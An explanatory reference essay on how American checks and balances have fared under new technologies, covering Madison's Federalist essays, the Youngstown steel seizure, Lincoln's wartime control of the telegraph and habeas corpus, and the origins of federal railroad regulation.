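# Checks and balances in the United States through technological change, from the telegraph to artificial intelligence

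## What the checks are and what they depend on

The US Constitution, ratified in 1788, divides the work of the federal government among three branches. Congress makes the laws, the president carries them out, and the courts decide cases under them. This division is the separation of powers. Checks and balances are the additional powers that let each branch block or correct the other two. For example, the president can veto a bill, and Congress can refuse the president money. The states keep their own governments, and elected and appointed civilians command the armed forces.

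None of the men who drafted the Constitution in 1787 had seen an electric telegraph or a steam railroad. Later inventions gave presidents, and sometimes companies, the means to direct distant armies from a desk, listen in on private conversations and destroy a city within an hour. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the latest of these inventions. There is a long record of how the old checks have worked when a new kind of power arrived, and understanding it requires knowing what the checks are and what they depend on.

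### What each branch can do to the others

A bill becomes law when both houses of Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate, pass it and the president signs it. If the president vetoes it, two thirds of each house can pass it anyway. A Republican Congress enacted the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a labor law discussed below, over Harry Truman's veto, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* recounts. But the veto favors a president who has already acted. His act stands if Congress does nothing, and he can veto a bill that would undo it, so undoing it by statute usually takes two thirds of both houses.

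Congress's most direct check is its control of spending. Nobody may draw on the Treasury without an appropriation, a law that permits spending for a stated purpose, and most agencies need a new one every year. The Senate must also confirm the president's choices for judge, ambassador and senior official before they take office. The Constitution has no general rule on who may fire officials, and presidents and Congress have long fought over that power. Congress can also remove officials for serious misconduct through impeachment. The House charges an official by majority vote, and the Senate tries the case. Conviction requires two thirds of the senators present and removes the official from office. The House has impeached three presidents, Andrew Johnson, Bill Clinton and Donald Trump (twice), but the Senate convicted none of them.

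Courts check the other branches through judicial review, the power to refuse to give effect to a statute or executive act that conflicts with the Constitution. The Constitution does not explicitly grant this power, and the Supreme Court claimed it in *Marbury v. Madison* in 1803. Judges can use it only after someone injured by the statute or act sues. They may then issue an injunction, an order to stop.

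The states make and enforce most criminal law, run the elections for Congress and the presidency, and have their own police and National Guard units. Valid federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. But Congress may not order state officials to administer a federal program, and a state can sue the federal government.

### Madison's argument for mixing the powers

Critics of the draft Constitution complained that all this overlap violated the separation it claimed to set up. James Madison of Virginia, who had done much of the designing, answered them in newspaper essays under the pen name Publius. In *The Federalist 47*, from January 30, 1788, he agreed that putting all powers in the same hands, whether of one person, a few or many, "may justly be pronounced the very definition of tyranny." But he argued that the critics had misread their authority, the French writer Montesquieu.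 Montesquieu's model of liberty was Britain, where the king could veto laws and the House of Lords heard final appeals. On Madison's reading, Montesquieu objected to one body holding the whole power of another, but accepted a body having a partial share in another's work, enough to obstruct it. Madison then went through the state constitutions and found that even those that most solemnly declared strict separation mixed the branches somewhere.

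Two days later, in *The Federalist 48*, he argued that the mixing was necessary. Written limits alone, which he called "parchment barriers", had already failed in the states. Virginia's constitution declared the branches separate but left the governor and the judges dependent on the legislature for their pay. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, complained that the legislature had begun deciding private disputes and routinely directing the executive. In Pennsylvania, an official council reviewed the record in 1783 and 1784 and found that the legislature had violated the right to jury trial, usurped executive powers and altered judges' salaries that the constitution had fixed.

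Madison published his remedy on February 6 in *The Federalist 51*, an essay that Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written. Madison argued that because officeholders can't be counted on to be virtuous, each office must give its holder the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. The means are powers like the veto, and the motive is ambition. A senator who enjoys being powerful will defend the Senate's powers because they are also his own. The states add what Madison called a "double security", since the state and federal governments check each other while the branches within each do the same. A large country also contains so many different interests that a majority intent on oppressing others is hard to form.

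Madison expected the danger to come from the legislature, and this part of his argument has aged badly. He thought executive power was so narrow and simple that any attempt at usurpation would be obvious at once and fail. That is true only when outsiders can see what the executive is doing and its tools remain modest.

### Who commands the armed forces

The Constitution splits military power as well. Article II makes the president commander in chief, while Article I gives Congress the power to declare war, to raise and support armies, to maintain a navy, to write the rules that govern both and to provide for calling out the militia. No appropriation for the army may run longer than two years, which is also the term of the House, so every newly elected House has to vote again on whether to pay for an army. In the Supreme Court case *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Robert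 Jackson wrote that Congress cannot take command away from the president, but only Congress can give him anything to command. He thought the Constitution made the president commander in chief to put a civilian over the soldiers, not to give the president military power over civilians. He also noted that Congress had limited the use of the army for law enforcement at home.

The arrangement also depends on the soldiers under the president, who swear to support and defend the Constitution. The Military Law Task Force, an advocacy group of lawyers, stresses in its *Illegal Orders FAQ* (2025) that this oath is not to the commander in chief or any other person. That is true, but enlisted soldiers also promise to obey the president's orders in accordance with military law.

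A soldier who disobeys a lawful order commits a crime. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial (2019), the handbook of military criminal law, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys it does so at his own peril. The inference does not cover a "patently illegal order", such as an order to commit a crime. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual, quoted in *Refusing Unlawful Orders* by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, requires soldiers to refuse "clearly illegal orders to commit violations of the law of war". According to a *Lawfare* article on the duty to obey, a soldier who followed orders can use them as a defense unless he knew they were unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known.

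This rule is a weaker protection than it sounds. Dan Maurer, a law professor, wrote in *Lawfare* in January 2026 that military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order and no duty, backed by a criminal penalty, to disobey one. He wants Congress to supply both, in a passage reprinted in Global Military Justice Reform's *What's a lawful order?* (2026). Ghiotto (2025) took up Justice Sonia Sotomayor's hypothetical in which a president orders SEAL Team 6, a Navy commando unit, to kill a political rival. The president could claim that the Constitution or Congress gave him the authority to issue the order, and the commandos would have few ways to tell whether the claim was valid. The Orders Project, a service that connects soldiers with lawyers, warns in its *Sourcebook* (2025) that soldiers risk discipline both for refusing a lawful order and for obeying one that later turns out to be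 unlawful. The rule works best against a crude order, such as one to shoot prisoners, and is much weaker against an order that comes with a plausible legal memorandum.

### The steel seizure of 1952

The standard example of a check that worked began with a wage dispute. In late 1951, while American troops were fighting in Korea, the steel companies and the United Steelworkers union could not agree on a new contract. Truman sent the dispute to a federal wage board, and the union postponed its strike. The board's recommendations satisfied the union, but the companies rejected them. On April 8, 1952, a few hours before the strike was due, Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress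 the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. According to *April 8, 1952* in the ABA Journal, the government's lawyers argued in the trial court that a president has unlimited power in a national crisis, that he also has the power to define the crisis, and that the courts had ratified this through decades of silence. Judge David Pine answered that several illegal acts in a row do not make the next one legal. On April 30 he ordered Sawyer to give up the mills, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, heard argument on May 12 and 13, and ruled on June 2, 55 days after the seizure.

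The Court held, six to three, that Truman had no power to seize the steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power has to come from a statute or from the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had voted down such a power in 1947 while debating Taft-Hartley. Nor did command of the armed forces allow the president to take private property at home to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, in dissent, thought his colleagues had lost sight of the war. He argued that Congress had appropriated $130 billion for defense and military aid since June 1950, and that the president had a duty to carry out the programs it had voted for, which needed steel.

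Jackson voted with the majority and wrote separately, and presidents and judges still cite his opinion more than Black's. He graded presidential power by what Congress had done about the subject:

- With Congress's authorization, express or implied, the president's power is at its maximum, since he has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate.
- Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", and the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
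- Against Congress's expressed or implied will, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

The steel seizure fell in the weakest grade because Congress had already passed laws on when the government may take property, and Truman had followed none of them. A weakness of the scheme is that a president can move from the weakest grade to the strongest, without asking anyone, by plausibly citing a statute that grants emergency or wartime powers. Jackson himself mentioned that the attorney general had listed 99 such statutes in 1939. He did not think judges could make up for a passive legislature, and wrote that "only Congress itself" could keep power "from slipping through its fingers."

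Truman gave up the mills the same day, and *Time* printed his letter telling Sawyer to relinquish them immediately. The steelworkers walked out and stayed out for nearly eight weeks, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steel Seizure Case*. On June 10, Truman told both houses in his *Special Message to the Congress on the Steel Strike* (1952) that peace or war hung in the balance, and he asked for a law letting him take the mills back. The Senate rejected this, 47 to 32, and then voted 49 to 30 to ask him to use Taft-Hartley, a course he had just called unfair and futile.

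No one had physically forced him to obey. Courts have no force of their own, and Hamilton conceded in *The Federalist 78* that judges depend on the executive even to carry out their judgments. The marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, and so ultimately for the president. When Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the army to produce a prisoner in *Ex parte Merryman* in 1861, the army refused.

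But a president also needs people's help to defy a court. To keep the mills after June 2, Truman would have needed Sawyer to ignore an injunction that named him, and company managers to keep taking Sawyer's instructions after they had just beaten him in the Supreme Court. He might also have needed soldiers at the gates. Presidents and judges both depend on people who can refuse to carry out their orders. That ability to refuse is a check, though the Constitution has no clause about it, and it weakens whenever a machine lets fewer people do the work.

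### Four conditions for a check to work

A check works if someone outside learns of the act, has legal authority to stop it, can act in time and is obeyed. Youngstown met all four of these conditions (knowledge, authority, time and compliance). They are this reference's own way of comparing cases, not a legal test that courts apply.

| Condition | What it requires | The steel seizure |
|---|---|---|
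| Knowledge | Someone outside learns of the act | Truman announced the seizure and reported it to Congress the next morning |
| Authority | That person may lawfully stop it | The owners could sue, and judges could issue an injunction |
| Time | The check comes before the harm is past repair | The Court ruled in 55 days, and the mills were still there to hand back |
| Compliance | Whoever holds the power obeys | Truman gave up the mills on the day of the ruling |

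The circumstances in Youngstown were unusually favorable to a check on the president. The government could not have seized the steel industry in secret. The injured parties were rich companies with excellent lawyers and an obvious injury, and the Supreme Court took the case before the appeals court had ruled on its merits. When a program is secret, a court with the authority to stop it cannot act until somebody finds out and sues. When an order takes effect within minutes, a judge has no time to block it first. Youngstown is good evidence that a president can lose in court and obey, but much weaker evidence about powers that are secret, fast or irreversible, which new technology has tended to supply.

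### Do parties do the checking, or politics?

Scholars now trust the motive less than any other part of Madison's design. In their 2006 article "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* describes its reception), Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that politicians defend their party before their branch. Members of Congress have good reason to investigate and obstruct the president when the other party controls Congress, but to help him when his own party does. The same party has controlled the presidency and Congress more often than not since 1832.

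The record gives them a good deal of support. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* observes that the Watergate investigation, the Church Committee's inquiry into the intelligence agencies and the Iran-Contra hearings all took place while the president's opponents held at least part of Congress. The same was true when the House impeached Trump in 2019 and 2021. Before the first trial, the Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, who was about to sit as a juror, said, "Everything I do during this, I'm coordinating with the White House counsel." Outside the Beltway's *Checks and Balances are not What they are Cracked up to be* cited the remark as proof that loyalty to party is stronger than loyalty to branch. Jackson wrote in 1952 that party loyalties are "sometimes more binding than law" and extend a president's control into the other branches.

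Gregory Elinson argues in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* (2023) that this account underrates conflict within parties. *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* supports his point. In 1952 Democrats held the White House and both houses of Congress, and every justice had been appointed by Truman or Franklin Roosevelt, also a Democrat. Most of the justices were Truman's friends and former political allies, according to Joshua Korman's primer on the case. Truman still lost, first in the Court and then in a Senate that his own party led. But Congress had left the matter alone during the 55 days of the seizure, and it was judges with life tenure who acted. The party thesis seems to explain Congress better than it explains courts. Dissent within a party can also be too small to change the outcome. Seven Republican senators voted to convict Trump in 2021, but the total was still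 ten votes short of the required two thirds.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that law restrains presidents at all. Vermeule (2011), in *Caesars or Tudors*, explained the thesis of their book *The Executive Unbound* with a comparison from the historian Thomas Macaulay. The Caesars kept republican forms but ruled through an army. The Tudor monarchs of England faced only weak legal checks, but they could not push oppression too far because the nation would have risen up and they could not have stopped it. On this view, an American president has a standing army like the Caesars but faces political limits like the Tudors. *University of Chicago Magazine* used Truman as an example of both, since he complained that his powers amounted to persuading people but also sent troops to Korea without a declaration of war. Pildes, in a review whose abstract Election Law Blog posted, wrote that scholars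 across the political spectrum had come to think presidents were largely free of legal limits.

The review *Law Matters* answers that legal rules regularly produce compliance even when it conflicts with the policy priorities of presidents and their supporters. Its evidence comes from case studies of national security policy by Jack Goldsmith, a former Justice Department official. Truman's surrender of the mills looks like another example. Posner and Vermeule could account for it too, since Truman was unpopular, had already announced that he would not run again, and would have hurt his party badly by defying the Court. Yet defiance would have done that damage largely because the public expected presidents to obey the Supreme Court, and that expectation is itself a product of law. *Law Matters* says that Posner and Vermeule nearly admit this in an aside.

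The two kinds of restraint are also harder to separate than the dispute suggests. *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (2012), Aziz Huq's review of the book, opens with a White House meeting on September 25, 2008, during the financial crisis. The Bush administration wanted hundreds of billions of dollars to rescue the banks but could not lawfully spend the money without an appropriation. Four days later the House voted the first bill down, and the administration had to come back with a revised one. Political calculation decided how the members voted, but the administration needed their votes because the Constitution did not let the president spend the money on his own.

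## The telegraph and emergency power in the Civil War

In the spring of 1861, after Confederate guns fired on Fort Sumter, a federal fort in South Carolina, Abraham Lincoln called Congress into special session but set the opening for July 4, eighty days away. In the meantime he blockaded the southern ports, enlarged the army and navy on his own authority, advanced Treasury money to private citizens to buy supplies without an appropriation, and let his generals hold prisoners without charge.

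Lincoln also had better tools for fighting a war than any president before him. During the Mexican War of 1846 to 1848, James Polk waited weeks for news from his generals, and his peace envoy negotiated the treaty after ignoring an order to come home. By 1861 the country had 50,000 miles of telegraph wire and 1,400 stations, only about a tenth of them in Confederate territory, according to The Civil War Monitor's *In the Line of Duty*. The northern railroads had nearly 25,000 miles of track, all privately owned, according to Civil War Months' *The U.S. Military Railroad* (2022).

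Lincoln spent his days at the War Department reading incoming telegrams, according to Civil War News' *Telegraph Men*. The army's telegraph service built 15,000 miles of line and handled about 6.5 million messages, according to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Telegraph*. Ulysses Grant, who became the Union's top general in 1864, recalled two-hour conversations by telegraph with Secretary of War Edwin Stanton. Railroads helped the War Department carry out its orders quickly. In the fall of 1863, it moved about 20,000 soldiers some 1,200 miles from Virginia to the Tennessee front in under two weeks.

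In one respect this strengthened civilian control of the military, since a general far from Washington could no longer make policy by himself. When Robert E. Lee proposed talks in March 1865, Lincoln had Stanton wire Grant not to discuss any political question with Lee. But the army, the newspapers and private citizens used the same wires, so officials who controlled the telegraph offices could also read private messages and hold back the news.

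### The seizure of stored telegrams

Telegraph companies kept copies of the messages they sent. At three in the afternoon on May 20, 1861, federal marshals entered telegraph offices across the North and seized the past year's copies, looking for evidence of northerners who were helping the rebellion. The letters of the federal prosecutors who organized the seizure are in *Series II Volume II* of the government's published war records. In New York, the prosecutor, E. Delafield Smith, told the marshal to act on "instructions received from Washington" and cited no warrant or statute. His orders covered messages that had a hostile purpose or concerned supplies for the South, and the marshal could agree to seal any packages that also held unrelated telegrams. The prosecutor in New Jersey instead took every telegram that four offices had sent or received within the year.

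The Fourth Amendment protects a person's papers from unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court had not ruled on whether it covered copies of telegrams in a company's files. The telegraph companies were best placed to ask a court to decide. They "mildly protested in order to place themselves right before their customers", Smith reported, and then offered every help. The prosecutor in Philadelphia also praised the loyalty of the men who ran the lines there. Unlike the steel companies in 1952, the telegraph companies lost nothing they valued much. The privacy at stake was their customers', and most customers could not know whether a marshal held their messages.

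The marshals had collected a year of private correspondence in an afternoon, but the government was limited by the labor of reading it by hand. Five days later, Smith estimated that he held 200,000 to 300,000 telegrams. He had nobody to spare for them, and he asked Washington for one "very intelligent, reliable person" to go through them all.

### The Act of January 31, 1862

Early in the war, Lincoln took control of the telegraph lines around Washington without a statute authorizing it. Congress passed one on January 31, 1862. The Act, which the Adjutant General's Office printed for army officers as *General Orders, No. 10*, authorized the president to take possession of any or all telegraph and railroad lines "when in his judgment the public safety may require it" and to put their officers and employees under military control and military law. In districts in rebellion, anyone who resisted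 the government's use of the lines or tried to damage them could face a court-martial and death. The Act moved Lincoln into the strongest category of presidential power under the framework Justice Jackson set out in 1952.

Congress attached two limits. Three Senate-confirmed commissioners would assess what the government owed the companies and submit their awards to Congress. The power to operate the lines would last no longer than was "necessary for the suppression of this rebellion." The second limit matters more here because the Act expired by its own terms, so no later Congress needed enough votes to repeal it over a veto. But Congress set no end date and named no one other than the president to decide when the rebellion was over.

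On February 25, 1862, Lincoln issued an executive order, signed for him by Stanton, taking possession of all telegraph lines from the next day. The order disclaimed any intention to interfere with the companies' ordinary affairs or with private business. It appointed Edward Sanford, president of the American Telegraph Company, as supervisor of messages and Anson Stager, a senior manager at Western Union, as superintendent of lines. On May 25 the War Department also took military possession of all railroads and told the companies to be ready to carry troops and munitions "to the exclusion of all other business", according to the newspaper notice in Civil War Notebook's *Seizure of Railroads* (2012). In practice the northern companies kept running their own trains, and the army mainly operated lines it had captured in the South.

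### Censorship and the House inquiry

The administration began censoring telegrams from Washington in April 1861. In August a group of reporters promised General George McClellan not to send anything that would help the enemy if the government cooperated with their other work. According to EBSCO's account, McClellan could not keep his side of the agreement because the censor, H. E. Thayer, worked for the State Department. William Seward, the secretary of state, ordered Thayer to stop all telegrams from the capital about civil as well as military operations. The reporters complained, and in December the House Judiciary Committee opened an inquiry.

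James Wilson of Iowa presented the committee's report in March 1862. It described the censor as ignorant of public affairs and almost entirely unfit for the job, according to a newspaper summary in Civil War Notebook's *The Censorship* (2012). He had let part of the president's annual message go to the *New York Herald* while holding back other papers' dispatches about it. He had also let through a stock tip about the *Trent* dispute, in which Britain threatened war after the navy seized two Confederate envoys from a British ship. On December 27 the censor received orders at two o'clock to suppress all news of how the dispute had ended. At 2:45 he passed a telegram from William Howard Russell, a London *Times* correspondent, that told a friend in New York to "act as though you heard some very good news". The committee thought anyone of ordinary discernment would have understood it, according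 to the extract in Civil War Notebook's *How Dr. Russell Got The Letter Of The Washington Telegraph Censor* (2012).

On April 16 the House resolved that the government should leave telegrams alone unless they would help the enemy or reveal military operations, or unless it needed the wires for itself "under authority of Congress", according to a newspaper column reprinted by Civil War Notebook. The resolution was a nonbinding opinion, and it came after Stanton had taken over the telegraph in February. By March 27 the War Department claimed to have replaced censorship with "military supervision" that left political and private messages free. The committee knew of no fault in the new system. Congress had exposed an abuse within a few months of the complaints, a good result for a wartime legislature, but it is hard to show that the inquiry caused the change.

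The most active congressional inquiry came from the Joint Committee on the Conduct of the War. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* recounts that the House voted unanimously and without debate on December 10, 1861, to join the Senate in creating it. Its chairman, Senator Benjamin Wade of Ohio, and his allies investigated failed battles and mostly wanted Lincoln to fight harder. They were a check on the generals, but not on the government's power over civilians.

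Stanton's control of the news was never close to complete. Under the February order, a newspaper that printed unauthorized military news lost the use of the telegraph and could not ship its copies by rail. Yet on June 18, 1863, two weeks before Gettysburg, the *Herald* printed the location of General Joseph Hooker's entire army of about 90,000 men. Congress never made it a crime to publish military secrets, and *The "Unfettered Press"* (Ferryman, 2014) found no editor or reporter convicted under the treason law of July 1862. It concludes that interference with the press was limited and mostly unsystematic. Lincoln needed favorable coverage, and northern papers had about 350 correspondents in the field.

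### The forged proclamation of May 1864

The worst episode began at 3:30 in the morning on May 18, 1864, when a messenger posing as an employee of the Associated Press delivered a forged presidential proclamation to newspapers in New York. It called for 400,000 more soldiers, less than a year after a draft had set off deadly riots in the city. Most of the papers checked it and left it out, according to NewseumED's *1864*, but the *World* and the *Journal of Commerce*, both critics of Lincoln, printed it. The forgery was close to the truth. Lincoln had signed a paper about drafting 300,000 men the night before, as he admitted in a note reproduced in the Lincoln Memorial Shrine's *The Gold Hoax*.

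General John Dix, the commander in New York, started an investigation, but Seward and Stanton wanted more. According to HistoryNet, Lincoln took their advice and ordered Dix to arrest the editors, owners and publishers, hold them for trial by a military commission and occupy their offices. Stanton also suspected the Independent Telegraph Company of carrying the forgery, and by evening soldiers had occupied its offices in New York and Philadelphia and arrested its managers and operators. The officer in Philadelphia reported that he was also detaining "a large number of private dispatches" (war records, *Series III Volume IV*). When Dix hesitated over the editors, Stanton wired him that the president's telegram was an order. Forty years earlier, a general in Dix's position would have had days to use his own judgment before Washington knew what he was doing.

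The company had done nothing wrong. Two journalists had written the proclamation to profit from a rise in the price of gold, and Lincoln let the newspapers reopen within days. The 1862 Act had given him authority over telegraph lines but not over printing presses. New York's Democratic governor, Horatio Seymour, had Dix prosecuted under state law. A grand jury declined to indict Dix, and a city judge then held him for further proceedings, but the case ended there. The prosecution could embarrass Dix, but the newspapers were printing again long before any court considered whether he had acted lawfully.

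### The courts and Congress during the war

The first judicial challenge also arose from attacks on telegraph lines and railroads. In April 1861 mobs in Maryland attacked Union troops on their way to Washington, destroyed railroad bridges and cut the telegraph lines to the capital. On April 27 Lincoln authorized General Winfield Scott to suspend habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a judge decide whether his detention is lawful. At two in the morning on May 25, soldiers arrested John Merryman, a landowner and militia officer whom they suspected of helping to destroy the bridges. The next day Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered General George Cadwalader, the commander of Fort McHenry, to bring Merryman to court.

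The record of the Maryland circuit court's *Ex parte Merryman* shows how little a judge could do. General Cadwalader sent a colonel with a letter that claimed the president's authority and asked for more time, but did not send the prisoner. Taney ordered a marshal to bring in the general for contempt, but the guards would not let the marshal through the gate. Taney excused the marshal from raising a posse because the army was obviously stronger. He then wrote that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus, because the suspension clause is in Article I, which deals with Congress, and even the English king could not suspend the right without Parliament. He added that courts and prosecutors were working normally in Baltimore, a few miles from Merryman's home.

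Lincoln defended his suspension of habeas corpus in a message to Congress on July 4, 1861. He argued that the Constitution does not specify which branch may suspend it, a point Ragsdale's *Ex parte Merryman and Debates on Civil Liberties During the Civil War* (2007) also makes, and that a rebellion could begin while Congress was away. He also asked whether all the laws but one should "go unexecuted" to avoid violating that one. His argument is strongest for April, when the capital was nearly cut off, and weaker for the months after Congress had assembled, when he could have asked for a statute and waited.

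Tillman (2015) shows in *Ex Parte Merryman* that Taney never ordered Merryman's release, although many lawyers write that Lincoln defied such an order. In his last order, Taney told the clerk to send the papers to the president. But the army disobeyed his earlier order to produce the prisoner, and Lincoln kept using the power that Taney had said he did not have. Merryman stayed in custody for seven weeks, until a civilian court that had charged him with treason granted him bail. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1867. Taney had helped keep the Maryland treason cases from coming to trial.

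In August 1861 Congress retroactively approved Lincoln's orders about the army and navy, but it did not explicitly approve his suspension of habeas corpus. The full Supreme Court first judged his conduct of the war in the *Prize Cases*, decided five to four on March 10, 1863. The owners of captured ships argued that the blockade was illegal before July 1861, when Congress recognized that a war existed. Justice Robert Grier answered that the president had to meet the war as he found it, "without waiting for Congress to baptize it with a name". The four dissenters thought that only Congress could give a rebellion the legal status of a war. Lincoln had appointed three of the five justices in the majority. By then the blockade was nearly two years old, so a ruling against it could not have undone it, though it could have cost the government money.

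Congress had finally legislated on prisoners a week earlier, in the Habeas Corpus Act of March 3, 1863, which passed the House 99 to 44 and the Senate without a recorded vote. The act authorized the president to suspend habeas corpus during the rebellion and gave officers who followed his orders a defense against lawsuits. In return, the government had to give judges lists of its civilian prisoners in states where federal courts still operated. If a grand jury met and did not indict a listed prisoner, the judge had to release him once he swore allegiance. The bargain was sensible, but the War Department supplied incomplete lists and kept trying civilians before military commissions. The army had convicted Clement Vallandigham, a former congressman from Ohio, for an antiwar speech. When he appealed in 1864, the Supreme Court held that it had no jurisdiction to review a military commission.

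The Supreme Court took a different view after the war. A military commission had sentenced Lambdin Milligan, an antiwar lawyer in Indiana, to hang for conspiring against the government. He petitioned a federal court on May 10, 1865, a month after Lee's surrender. The Supreme Court ordered his release in April 1866 and published its reasons that December. All nine justices agreed that the commission had no power to try him, since Indiana's courts were open and a grand jury had met without indicting him. Five also held that even Congress could not authorize military trials of civilians where civilian courts were open. Justice David Davis, who had managed Lincoln's campaign for the nomination in 1860, wrote the opinion. He acknowledged that during the rebellion "the temper of the times did not allow that calmness in deliberation" which a legal question needs.

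### How the powers ended

The powers Lincoln had held shrank quickly after his death in April 1865. The army had grown from about 16,000 soldiers before the war to about a million in May 1865. It discharged some 800,000 of them by mid-November and had fewer than 60,000 in 1866. The government began returning the captured railroads to their owners in August 1865 and closed the military telegraph in 1866. In December 1865 President Andrew Johnson restored habeas corpus in most of the North.

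Elections continued throughout the war. Lincoln's party lost about two dozen House seats and the governorship of New York in 1862. In August 1864 he expected to lose reelection and wrote a private memorandum promising to cooperate with his successor. He won in November with 55 percent of the vote against McClellan, whom he had dismissed from command two years earlier. The voting was not entirely fair, since soldiers stood near the polls in several border states. But the states ran the elections, and the opposition campaigned openly and printed hundreds of newspapers.

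Much of the evidence, especially the expiry clause in the 1862 Act and the speed of demobilization, suggests that the system held because the powers lapsed, but the lapse depended heavily on circumstances. The war had a recognizable end, a million soldiers were very expensive, and most of them wanted to go home. A president who wanted to keep the army would have needed Congress to pay for it and the volunteers to stay. In the South, the military powers did not lapse. The *Constitutionalist* of Augusta, Georgia, printed Davis's opinion in *Milligan* on January 6, 1867, under the heading *Illegality of Military Commissions to Try Civilians*. The ruling did not stop Congress from placing Georgia and nine other southern states under military government over Johnson's veto two months later, or from taking away the Supreme Court's jurisdiction over a Mississippi editor's challenge to his military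 detention in 1868. Congress had strong reasons to act, since southern officials were failing to protect freed slaves from violence.

The courts failed to check emergency power during the war. Taney knew of Merryman's arrest and ruled within days, but the army did not comply. The government complied with *Milligan* in 1866, but only when it no longer needed the power, and the ruling did nothing for people the army had locked up in 1862. This does not show that the whole system failed, because voters could have removed Lincoln in 1864 while he still commanded the army and the telegraph. I would put more weight on that election than on *Milligan*, though it protected antiwar editors and prisoners only as far as other voters cared about them.

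Nobody settled whether the marshals needed a warrant on May 20, 1861. The Act of 1862 expired without setting any rule about the privacy of telegrams. When the government began intercepting messages in the next century, it again relied on cooperative companies.

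## Railroads, monopolies and the first federal regulator, 1877 to 1911

The railroads that carried Lincoln's armies belonged to private companies, and the country's track grew from about 35,000 miles in 1865 to more than 160,000 in 1890. A farmer in Illinois or Kansas could now sell grain in New York, but the railroad decided how much of the price he kept. This time the new technology gave power to company managers rather than to the president. The Constitution's checks restrain officials, so the states and Congress had to create new checks on companies.

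### Why the shorter trip cost more

Building a second line to a small town was rarely profitable, so many towns had only one railroad. A farmer in such a town could pay the rate, haul his crop by wagon or not ship it at all. Between large cities, several railroads usually competed. Most of a railroad's costs, such as interest on the money borrowed to lay track, stayed the same however much it carried. On a competitive route, a manager would therefore accept any rate that more than covered the extra fuel and labor. According to Oxford University Press's notes on the *Wabash* case, competition could push long-haul prices below the cost of running the lines, and railroads made up the difference on short hauls.

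In *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois* (1886), the U.S. Supreme Court described two shipments that the Wabash railroad charged for on the same day and carried to New York on the same line. The railroad charged 15 cents per hundred pounds, or $39, for a carload of 26,000 pounds from Peoria, Illinois. It charged two thirds more, 25 cents per hundred pounds or $65, for a carload of the same weight and class from Gilman, Illinois, which was 86 miles closer to New York.

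Suppose each car added $30 to the railroad's costs. The Peoria car would then have contributed $9 toward the interest on the track, and the Gilman car $35. The railroad was better off carrying the Peoria freight for $39 than losing it to a rival. But a grain dealer in Gilman could not compete with one in Peoria, however well he ran his business.

Railroads also favored large shippers with secret refunds, called rebates. In 1885 a small Ohio railroad charged Standard Oil 10 cents a barrel to carry oil and charged George Rice, a competing independent refiner, 35 cents. It then paid Standard 25 of the 35 cents it had collected from Rice.

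Railroads used politics to protect these arrangements. They gave free passes to legislators, judges and newspaper editors, and hired many of the best lawyers in each state capital. State legislatures chose US senators until 1913, so a railroad that was powerful in one capital could also gain an ally in the Senate. Leland Stanford, the president of the Southern Pacific, was a senator for California when the Senate debated railroad regulation, and he spoke against the bill.

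### The states try first

In the early 1870s, farmers in the Granger movement, a network of rural associations, helped persuade midwestern legislatures to limit what railroads and grain warehouses could charge. The companies argued that a state took their property without due process of law if it set their prices. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two on March 1, 1877, in *Munn v. Illinois*, a case about a Chicago grain elevator. According to Oxford University Press's summary of Chief Justice Morrison Waite's opinion, a state could regulate property "clothed with a public interest", meaning property whose use affects the whole community. In companion cases, the Court upheld state control of railroad rates and said that states could regulate interstate traffic that concerned their own people until Congress did.

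The state laws had mixed results. The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* describes state regulation as ineffective, incompetent and even corrupt. Their legal foundation lasted nine years. Illinois had banned railroads from charging as much for a short trip as for a longer one over the same road, and it prosecuted the Wabash over the Gilman carload. The Supreme Court ruled for the railroad, six to three, on October 25, 1886. Justice Samuel Miller wrote that a shipment from Illinois to New York was a single voyage, and that only Congress could regulate its price, even for the part inside Illinois.

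Miller had joined the majority in 1877, and he admitted that the earlier opinions could support Illinois. He explained that the Court had been so occupied with whether any legislature could limit rates that it had barely considered which one. He also had a practical objection. Under the Illinois rule, the railroad might comply by raising the Peoria rate to 25 cents instead of lowering the Gilman rate. That is a real difficulty with banning price discrimination, but it was hardly a reason to leave Gilman with no regulator at all. Congress had passed no law on interstate rates, so the ruling removed the only check there was. (Congress and the states are now arguing over a similar division of authority for AI.)

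### The Interstate Commerce Act

Congress had considered more than 150 railroad bills in nearly twenty years, according to the encyclopedia entry *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. Three months after *Wabash*, it passed the Interstate Commerce Act by votes of 43 to 15 in the Senate and 219 to 41 in the House. Grover Cleveland signed the act on February 4, 1887.

The Act required "reasonable and just" charges. It banned rebates and pooling, in which competing railroads divided traffic or earnings among themselves. It also prohibited charging more for a short trip than for a longer one that included it, but only "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions." To enforce these rules, Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the first federal regulator of an industry. Its five members served six-year terms. No more than three could belong to one party,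 and none could own railroad stock. The Act allowed the president to remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, a clause that started a long dispute over presidential control.

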